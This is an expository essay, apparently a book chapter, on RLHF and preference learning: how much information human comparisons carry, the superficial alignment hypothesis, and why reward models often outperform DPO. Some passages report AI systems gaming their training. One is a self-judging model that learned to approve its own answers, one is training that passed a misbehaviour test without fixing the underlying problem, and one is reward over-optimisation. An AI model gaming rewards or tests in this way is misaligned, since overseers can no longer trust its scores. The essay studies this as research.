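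Meta collected Llama 2's million comparisons over a series of models, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate once the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Many of the comparisons therefore served to keep the reward model up to date, so the total doesn't show that a general assistant needs a million. InstructGPT reached its results with far fewer, but it was compared with GPT-3, which was easier to beat than the assistants Meta had to compete with in 2023.

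The last three rows of the table show how the meaning of "little data" has changed. A developer today can spend almost nothing on human comparisons and still depend on earlier labellers' judgements, which don't appear in the developer's own count.

Published counts can leave out human judgements in other ways too. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' own votes as the sign of quality, and then on crowdworkers' comparisons. Anthropic also discarded any crowdworker's comparison that expressed only the weakest preference on the scale. The final dataset therefore contained fewer judgements than Anthropic had paid for, and far fewer than the number of human opinions the reward models had learned from.

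## The argument that the base model already has the abilities

InstructGPT's rankings held at most 610,000 bits, far too few to teach a model French, programming or how a short story works. The usual explanation is that they didn't need to, because GPT-3 had already learned these things from its pretraining text. On this view, RLHF is mostly elicitation, which means getting a model to reliably use abilities it already has.

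The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining supplies the ability.
2. The base model shows the ability only some of the time.
3. Comparisons therefore only have to specify which of the model's existing behaviours people want.
4. Specifying a behaviour takes little information.

The last premise follows from counting bits. Picking one book out of a million takes about twenty bits, however long the book is, but specifying its text would take far more. The reweighting formula also describes selection, because the scores only change how often the policy gives answers that the starting model could already give.

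The second premise explains why preference training can make the model more useful. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways a base model fails as an assistant: it repeats the question, makes up more questions, adds background without answering, or answers in a form that people don't like. A model can fail in any of these ways even when it is able to answer correctly.

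The first premise needs a test, because otherwise a defender could call any skill that appears after training "latent". Most researchers have tested it by looking for the smallest intervention that brings out an ability, measuring its size in examples, parameters or words of prompt.

### A thousand examples

The best-known version of the argument is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The formats are the kinds of text in the pretraining data, such as lists of exercises, forum quarrels and encyclopaedia entries. An assistant needs only a few of them. The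 hypothesis goes further than the four premises, because someone can believe that training mostly elicits abilities without believing that it changes only format.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a public dataset. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

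When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of the model's helpfulness stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality and style, without changing how many there were, raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA was trained without any dialogues, and in ten live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. A new version, trained from the same base model with 30 dialogues added to the data, failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty dialogues can't contain much about how conversation works, so the base model must have learned most of that from its pretraining text.

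LIMA is weaker evidence about comparisons. It was trained only on demonstrations, so it supports the claim that a little data is enough, but not the claim that the data should be human choices. DaVinci003 also started from a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it is little evidence about the two training methods. After training on a thousand examples, LIMA usually answered well, but Zhou and colleagues note that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

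### Small updates and plain prompts

Developers can also adapt a model by training very few numbers. The most common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large table of weights unchanged and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* cites the small share of parameters that LoRA trains, usually under 1 per cent, as one of the standard arguments that adaptation is superficial.

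It is the weakest of the three, because 0.4 per cent of a model with 7 billion parameters is 28 million numbers, or about 450 million bits at 16 bits each. An update of that size could encode much more than a change of format.

Prompting is better evidence because it doesn't change any of the model's weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, with a general description of a good assistant and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. They put it before each request to a base model and had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score the replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages over 1,000 requests.

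| Base model | Request in a plain template | With the URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (demonstrations) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompt worked best on the stronger base models, which is what we would expect if the ability comes from pretraining. On the weakest one, RLHF still did slightly better than the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that a good prompt closed nearly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

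But the information in URIAL's prompt came from what other companies had learned from their labellers. Lin and colleagues modelled their sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they suppose that those models write so many lists because their reward models had learned from human feedback. They adapted the description of a good assistant from the one Meta supplied with the tuned Llama 2. The prompt is only 1,011 tokens long, which is good evidence that specifying the behaviour takes little information, but somebody still had to find out what people like.

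The same paper examines which words training changes. It takes answers from the tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and checks, at each token, how the base model ranks that token given everything before it. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7 per cent of the time, and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens that training changed were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about dog breeds, the base model already ranked first the words that carried the facts, including "Chihuahua".

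These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. In an answer of 200 tokens, 22.3 per cent is about 45 tokens, and the base model on its own could go off in another direction at any of them. The differences were largest in the first few tokens, where a different choice matters most. For example, a response that begins "Thank you for asking! The" goes on to answer the question, while one that begins with another question goes on to list more questions.

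### Measuring the adaptation in bits

Examples, parameters and prompts are different units, so it is hard to tell whether the three kinds of evidence agree. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues convert them all to bits. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program may also use a model's weights free of charge, the definition becomes

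C(task at score δ, given the model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ with the model's help

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, a short program can perform well if it uses the base model, but only a long program can perform well without it.

Nobody can calculate the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. The researchers built three kinds. The first contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and puts in front of each question. The second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The third contains the weights of a LoRA update. The model itself compresses the text, so a passage that it predicts well takes up few bits. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

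Without help, the three open models tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. A different program, of 3,992 bits, raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

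A control experiment shows that the ability came from pretraining. When the researchers applied the same methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, the best program they found solved 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6 per cent for the best program with the pretrained weights.

Instruction following required longer programs. On IFEval, which tests explicit requirements that software can check, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Although a few hundred bytes can be enough for a good score, the smallest model, SmolLM3, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself.

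InstructGPT's rankings held at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits. This is at least 34 times the length of the mathematics program and less than a sixteenth of the length at which instruction following peaked. But the limit on the rankings' information and these lengths measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that the rankings held plenty of information for mathematics or too little for instruction following.

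The program lengths measure only the finished programs, not the search that found them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a full training set for each task and tried many settings to find a short program that worked. The rankings, by contrast, are raw data, and much of that data was noise or repetition.

The rankings also aren't enough on their own to rebuild InstructGPT from GPT-3. That would take the prompts, the answers that labellers ranked, and the demonstrations from the first stage. The model could regenerate its own answers, but not what people wrote. The demonstrations come to about 620,000 tokens, so even at 2 bits per token they would add more than a million bits. The models also differ, and a score on IFEval doesn't measure the same thing as a win rate among OpenAI's customers.

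Both figures are small compared with the size of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the large GPT-3 takes up 2.8 trillion bits, more than four million times the most information the rankings could hold.

### Carrying over to French and code

If comparisons only specify a behaviour, they should change what the model does even on tasks that labellers hardly ever saw, whereas teaching abilities one by one should affect only the tasks covered by the data. InstructGPT's training data was over 96 per cent English and contained very little code.

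Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, also in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and InstructGPT gave an explanation. GPT-3's French was fine, and it did answer the code question about half the time. But it lacked the habit of following instructions, which InstructGPT had apparently learned in a form general enough to cover another language.

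This evidence fits the premise about specification well, but it is limited. The researchers picked prompts that showed the effect and did not measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and its explanation of the code was not quite right.

LIMA reports that, of 20 answers to requests unlike anything in the model's training data, 45 per cent were excellent and 20 per cent failed. The sample is small, but these results are not far from those on more familiar requests.

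The carry-over also has gaps. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. GPT-3 had surely learned from its training text that people don't eat socks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT went along with false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. The data showed how to answer questions but included almost no examples of questions that deserve a correction.

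### Scores that keep rising with more data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that models kept improving as they were fine-tuned on more examples. If a model already has an ability, a handful of examples should be enough to bring all of it out. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of up to about 10,000 examples, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in data, such as from 100 examples to 1,000, multiplied the score by about the same factor.

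They then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the amount of data grew.

Another of their experiments gives a reason to be cautious about relying on win rates. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with solutions, then tested both on new mathematics problems of the same kind.

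| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Share of problems on which GPT-4o preferred its answer | 84.4% | 0.24% |

The judge almost always chose the model that was usually wrong, because that model wrote like a chatbot. This doesn't always happen, since the judge favoured the more accurate model on questions that require several steps. But because it can happen, LIMA's good results with human judges can't show that 1,000 examples brought out everything the base model could do.

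Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never specified a required level of performance, which is why their definition includes a target score. Olmo3-32B needed a program of 4,358 bits to reach 72.2 per cent in mathematics, and one of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as much information, to reach 78.4 per cent. Most of the ability took little information to bring out, while the last few points took far more. That seems a fair description of both sets of results, but it partly supports the critics, since developers compete over those last points.

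In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), Lambert regards most post-training as elicitation, but he thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong because post-training changes much more than style. He compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a fixed chassis and engine and finds most of its speed in later adjustments. In his example, a second round of post-training raised the average score of one open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining untouched. He grants that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is really new.

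It is easier to tell whether a model already had a fact than whether it already had a skill. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3's training data supposedly ended. The base model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on reasoning questions that contained no recent news, it answered 32 per cent correctly. The new data can't have supplied the answers, so the model must have become better at recalling or guessing from what it had. Adding facts that a model lacks is much harder. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, calls it "highly data-inefficient" to acquire knowledge from a small specialised collection of texts after pretraining, and addresses this by generating large amounts of synthetic text from the collection. If adding knowledge takes that much data, a few tens of thousands of comparisons can't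 have added much.

### Reasoning and the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of training from the rest. They kept the base Llama 2 fixed except for its output layer, and trained that layer to imitate the tuned Llama 2. The modified model could choose different words, but all the processing before that choice stayed the same.

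This was enough to reproduce the entire improvement on tests of toxic and harmful answers. On average it recovered 78 per cent of the gain on truthfulness and 58 per cent of the gain on grade-school mathematics. The larger of the two models, for example, went from solving 6.6 per cent of the mathematics problems to solving 22.6 per cent, while the fully tuned version solved 32.4 per cent.

In one problem, the task was to find the total price of some pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and found the three correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but incorrectly added them to get $894. The fully tuned model gave the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layout of an answer is superficial, and that keeping track of the numbers requires changes deeper in the network.

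Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to define superficial knowledge as whatever retraining the last layer can bring out. They also found that retraining this layer gave programs that were both longer and less accurate than the alternatives. Their objection to the definition is a good one. The output layer of the smaller Llama 2 has about 131 million weights, so replacing it is a large change, even though it is confined to one layer. A prompt is tiny by comparison, yet it affects the calculation in every layer. A one-paragraph prompt can therefore bring out an ability that a new output layer cannot.

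The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of comparisons in particular, because Meta also trained its tuned Llama 2 on demonstrations, and the improvement in arithmetic could have come from those.

### Reinforcement learning that seems to add ability

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise scores far above the base model's. According to Interconnects, a base model trained this way on some mathematics problems learns to write out a long chain of reasoning, and then does better on other reasoning tests too. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems achieved more in mathematics than fine-tuning on as many as 14.3 million worked examples. Lambert argues that so few problems could hardly have taught the model the subject, so the training must have reinforced habits it had already picked up from its pretraining text.

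However, the number of problems understates how much information the model receives. The model attempts each problem many times, and a program grades every attempt. With 5,000 problems and 64 attempts per problem in each of ten passes, the model receives 3.2 million grades, more than the number of human comparisons used for Llama 2.

Eliciting is also hard to distinguish from teaching when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 60 per cent of the time. This counts as elicitation, because the base model could already do every step. But for anyone who wanted the problem solved, the model has gained an ability. If training continues on harder problems, where each new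 skill depends on those it has just made reliable, we can soon learn very little about what the final model can do from the base model's own attempts.

The argument about human comparisons still holds, because it doesn't have to apply to all reinforcement learning. On standard tests, the small InstructGPT's abilities were about the same after training on human feedback as before.

### Alignment training that generalises poorly

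The French and code examples suggest that a little data can specify a general rule, but developers have had less success shaping a model's values. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Earlier that year, for example, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) described training models on situations close to those in a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on the test but no better on separate audits. The researchers consider such training risky because the test then misses a problem that mostly remains. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, did improve behaviour, although neither resembled the tests.

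The third premise is the problem. A set of examples always fits more than one rule. A model that behaves well in 1,000 training scenarios may have learned to behave well in general or only in scenarios of that sort, and the data fit both rules. Which rule it adopts depends on what it had learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

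Following instructions may be an easy case. The pretraining text contains many examples of people asking for things and getting them, in every major language and in code, so a few examples are enough to pick out the pattern "do what the prompt asks". A particular set of values that holds up under pressure is probably much rarer in that text, and many similar sets of values would fit the same examples. If so, the small amount of information in a set of comparisons is enough only where pretraining has already made the intended rule the obvious one.

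## The argument that judging is easier to learn than writing

Training a reward model on comparisons and then using reinforcement learning usually gets better results than fitting the policy directly to the same comparisons, as DPO does. Yet if the comparisons only select among abilities that the model already has, trainers could skip the reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the extra stage helps, when in theory it can only do harm.

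The reward model and DPO both start from a language model and learn from the same comparisons. Fitting a reward model can lose some of the information in the labellers' choices but can't add any (the data processing inequality). Sampling new answers from the policy adds no information either, because the reward model scores them rather than a person.

### Why both routes should reach the same policy

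Swamy and colleagues turn this puzzle into a theorem. Any policy π implies a score for each answer, as the derivation of DPO showed. With β at 1, the score is

r(A) = log(π(A)/π₀(A))

Direct training looks for the policy whose implied scores make the labellers' choices most probable. Call that policy π̂. Now suppose the reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions that policies can imply, no more and no fewer. It minimises the same loss on the same comparisons over the same set of functions, so it must end up with the scores that π̂ implies. Reinforcement learning then multiplies each starting probability by e to the power of the score:

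π₀(A) × e^(r(A)) = π₀(A) × π̂(A)/π₀(A) = π̂(A)

The two-stage method also ends at π̂, regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well the pairs are chosen. This assumes that both methods find the exact optimum and that the network can represent π̂.

### The advantage in practice

To test whether the theorem describes real training, Swamy and colleagues made the two methods as similar as they could. They used the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 experiment, with about 93,000 comparisons, and Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy, apart from one added layer that outputs the score, and the same starting point and data.

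Both methods even used the same optimiser, DPO. In the two-stage method, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. The paper calls this "online" training, although no person judged any of the new summaries.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the results of the two-stage method. Applying the method to a policy already trained with DPO on the comparisons also improved that policy, without new human data. A second pass of ordinary DPO did not explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller fractions of the comparisons, the two-stage method stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead in win rate.

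### Explanations that fall short

One possible explanation is that DPO is worse at keeping the policy near its starting model. It computes its loss only on answers in the dataset, so the policy can drift on other answers. But earlier work had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap, and in these experiments both methods used the same form of regularisation. Swamy and colleagues conclude that regularisation contributes to the gap but can't fully explain it.

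On-policy samples might instead make it easier to search for a good policy, just as filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to finish even when the original squares already determine the solution. To test this, the researchers added enough new prompts to nearly triple the number of machine-labelled pairs. The extra pairs should have helped if this explanation were right, but the win rate barely changed.

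A reward model might also make better use of varied data, and the human comparisons included summaries from many models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. The two-stage method now only matched DPO when it started from the supervised model, but it still brought an improvement when it started from the DPO policy, so varied data can't be the only source of its advantage.

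Another possible explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. This turned out to be true, but the reward models were already more accurate on new comparisons between familiar kinds of answers, so something else must have made judging easier to learn.

### A simpler rule to learn

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that the rule for judging is simpler than the rule for writing. Computer scientists call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, someone who judges a route only has to check that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while someone who walks the maze has to know which way to turn at every junction.

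When a policy writes a summary token by token, its probability for the next token has to account for every continuation that could follow, while a reward model scores the finished summary. Fitting a policy directly to comparisons therefore means learning all the token choices at once. In the two-stage method, training the reward model first finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by that rule. This limits the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, instead of every policy the network could represent.

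The explanation also depends on networks having a bias towards simple functions, so that they learn a simple rule from fewer examples even when they could represent a complicated one. Counting functions isn't enough, because the reward model and the policy in the experiment could represent equally many. A good deal of evidence supports such a bias, though researchers disagree about its cause.

For summaries, the judging rule does seem fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. InstructGPT fits the same pattern, since it used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

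The account also makes a risky prediction, which is that the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that the model had almost no planning to do. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. The two-stage method improved the DPO policy's win rate by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human-written summary. A judge now has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it out. The two-stage method brought no improvement, although a second pass of DPO raised the score slightly.

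Both results match the prediction, but each test changed more than the gap between judging and writing. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve them. The wording of a particular human summary can't be predicted from the post, so the reward model may just have predicted ROUGE-L poorly, in which case it wouldn't have helped under any of the explanations.

If this account is right, the advantage should also vanish once there are enough comparisons to settle every choice the writer has to make. The lead holds steady at 10 to 12 points, so 93,000 comparisons may be far too few for that.

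### How many comparisons a simple judge could save

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) use a small mathematical example to show that a reward model can need fewer comparisons than DPO. A model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, but the error of DPO shrinks only in proportion to d/n. This is because the best policy's preference for a first token also depends on how the starting model would continue from it, which involves features that don't affect the first token's reward.

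If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The gap may be smaller for real preferences. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an effective reward model used 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of its features. With 5 per cent of 4,096 features, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.4. The proof also requires the reward model's training to search specifically for a small set of relevant features, which ordinary training doesn't do.

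Their experimental results were consistent with the proof. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. The reward model judged new pairs more accurately than the scores implied by DPO, especially when there were few comparisons.

A bad reward model can make two-stage training worse than DPO. Shi and colleagues froze most of the reward model's layers so that it couldn't learn the true scores, and DPO then produced the better policy. When they instead gave reinforcement learning a perfect reward model and froze half of the policy's layers, two-stage training did better. Two-stage training is therefore likely to work better only if the network can learn to judge well from the available comparisons.

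### A policy that can judge but not write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained with DPO can learn to judge answers without becoming likely to write correct ones. Having to learn to write at the same time therefore doesn't explain why DPO judges less well. A policy can score every correct answer 3 points above every incorrect one, with β at 1, while its chance of writing a correct answer rises no more than twentyfold. If that chance began at one in a billion, it would reach at most 20 in a billion.

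The researchers demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that no fast general method can find one. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new examples, a separate reward model was 98.0 per cent accurate. The scores implied by the directly trained policy were 99.3 per cent accurate, but that policy produced no correct routes.

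On ordinary text, the scores implied by DPO are usually less accurate than those of a separate reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* had already reported this for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Razin and colleagues trace the problem to wording. Raising the probability of "I agree" lowers the probability of other openings, including some with the same meaning. A reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

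In one experiment, researchers trained reward models and policies to prefer a few handwritten answers that agreed with a statement to a few that disagreed. With the original wording, the reward models and the policies' implied scores both got every pair right. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the reward models still got every pair right, but the policies' scores were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on general chat data also did better than the policies' scores on paraphrased and translated answers, but the policies' scores were at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

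This is a serious challenge to the account that Swamy and colleagues prefer. Judging is far easier than writing for Hamiltonian cycles, yet the separate reward model had no advantage as a judge. DPO's scores could be less accurate because they are sensitive to wording, even if judging were no easier than writing. But that sensitivity doesn't obviously explain why the separate reward model's advantage disappears with two-word summaries, since the proof of this weakness concerns single-token answers. There is good evidence that separate reward models often judge better, but the reason is still disputed.

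### People who judge and networks that judge

The claim that judging is easier than writing can be about people or about networks. If people find judging easier, each comparison takes little effort, and a policy can learn to write better than its labellers do. If networks find judging easier to learn, trainers need fewer comparisons. Either claim can be true without the other. People know at once whether a joke is funny, but the rule behind their reaction is probably so complicated that a network would need many examples to learn it. Checking a long Hamiltonian cycle is tedious for a person, but a fairly small network learned to do it almost perfectly.

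The labelling times for summaries support the claim about people, since comparing two took about a third as long as writing one.

The clearest evidence from neural networks concerns facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. After each training pass, they asked the models to supply the fact and to say whether a suggested answer was right. All the models learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce the answers much more than their ability to recognise them.

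But the models were also lenient judges. When the researchers changed a fact and trained them on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as true. The training sentences included no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

These models learned from statements rather than comparisons, and each fact had one correct answer. Davidson and colleagues distinguish such factual gaps from computational ones, such as the gap between checking a Hamiltonian cycle and finding one, and from aesthetic ones, where we recognise quality that we can't produce. Preferences about summaries are closer to aesthetic judgement, which is much harder to test because nobody can look up the right answer. The experiment therefore supports the claim about reward models only by analogy.

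A simple judging rule can also help a model learn from demonstrations. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider questions with many correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce how the demonstrators write, including their choice of method and wording. The paper proves that this can fail even when the rule for correctness is simple. Its alternative method learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrators, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules.

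That bound is enormous for a real network. A reward model with 6 billion parameters of 32 bits each could represent up to 2 to the power of 192 billion rules, and the logarithm of that number is 192 billion bits. Tens of thousands of labels can be enough only if the rule people follow is far simpler than the network that learns it, or if pretraining has already taught the network most of that rule.

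### Long proofs and subtle bugs

Both claims become doubtful when a mistake is hard to find. Suppose a labeller compares two long proofs, one of which contains a subtle error, and has a 10 per cent chance of finding it but otherwise guesses. The labels are right 55 per cent of the time and carry about 0.007 bit each. InstructGPT's labels carry an estimated 0.36 bit each, so trainers would need about 50 times as many of the proof labels to get the same information. Writing a new proof, or rewriting a short function, might be less work than finding the mistake in somebody else's.

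The problem gets worse if labellers who can't find the error pick the tidier proof. Preferring tidy proofs is a much simpler rule than preferring correct ones, so a network with a bias towards simple rules will readily learn it. This bias reduces the number of comparisons needed when the true rule is simple, but here it can lead the reward model to learn the wrong rule, however many comparisons there are.

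Suppose instead that all the labels are correct, perhaps because the trainers planted the errors themselves. Judging may still be hard for the network to learn. A Hamiltonian cycle is easy to check because the checker can look at one step at a time. But a subtle bug may depend on how distant parts of a program interact, so a judge that can find it has to understand nearly as much as a competent programmer. Similarly, the judge in the ROUGE-L experiment needed the same knowledge as the writer.

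Trainers can sometimes make judging easier by splitting it into smaller questions. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each requirement of a prompt separately and used the share of requirements met as the reward. This raised scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by up to 11.1 points. If the judge's errors are independent, averaging over more requirements makes the reward less noisy. But averaging gives partial credit, so a proof with 99 sound steps and one fatal error would score 99 per cent.

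The same experiments show that training with an unreliable judge can make a model worse. When a single model both wrote the answers and judged them, it learned to say that nearly every requirement had been met, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps. To prevent this, Dash and colleagues had to add training on labelled judgements and a penalty for approving too much. An ordinary reward model can't become more lenient in this way, because its weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

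### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

When a program can judge the answers perfectly, nobody has to learn to judge, so any remaining advantage of reinforcement learning must come from something else. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with counting problems and a 4-billion-parameter model. It compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with rejection sampling, which fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. Both methods used the same problems and the same checking program. The "selected" problems below are those from the mixed set that the untrained model solved in some but not all of its eight attempts.

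| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Selected | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The untrained model solved 67.3 per cent, so rejection sampling had hardly helped. When Chaudhry drew new answers from the improving model in three rounds, rejection sampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. GRPO drew new answers 300 times and also learned from the wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Other researchers whom Chaudhry cites found that filtered supervised training performed about as well as GRPO when it used new answers in every round. In one study of models that process images, supervised training on well-chosen examples even did better on unfamiliar data.

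Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found almost no benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,200 perfect demonstrations of how to diagnose faults in AI training jobs, and its score on the harder tasks rose from 0.309 to 0.828. Another 60 steps of training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, brought the score to 0.830. On the main group of tasks, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On unfamiliar versions of the tasks it added 0.33 points, just large enough to distinguish from zero. GRPO without the demonstrations reached only 0.325.

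Sixty steps is a short run, and few developers have perfect demonstrations. But Sagtani and Garg also found a likely reason for the small gain. After supervised training, the model tended to make the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks that it hadn't mastered, its three test answers all got the same score. That left GRPO with few score differences to learn from.

Before training, Chaudhry's model could already solve 98 per cent of a sample of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO did not increase that share, but it made the model succeed more reliably on problems it could already solve occasionally. The demonstrations in Sagtani and Garg's experiment, by contrast, supplied answers that their model hardly ever found by itself, and a judge can't supply those, however easy judging is to learn.

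## What happens when the learned reward is pushed too far

Reinforcement learning finds answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake. The answers improve at first as the score rises, but past some point they stop improving and then get worse, while the score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

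### A few overrated answers

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. A fifth are good (true quality 1), nearly all the rest are plain (0), and one in 1,000 is a dud (−1). The reward model scores the good and plain answers correctly but gives every dud a 3. Across all the language model's answers, the reward model's scores are only 0.004 too high on average, and it misranks about 2 pairs in 1,000. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model gives the following averages.

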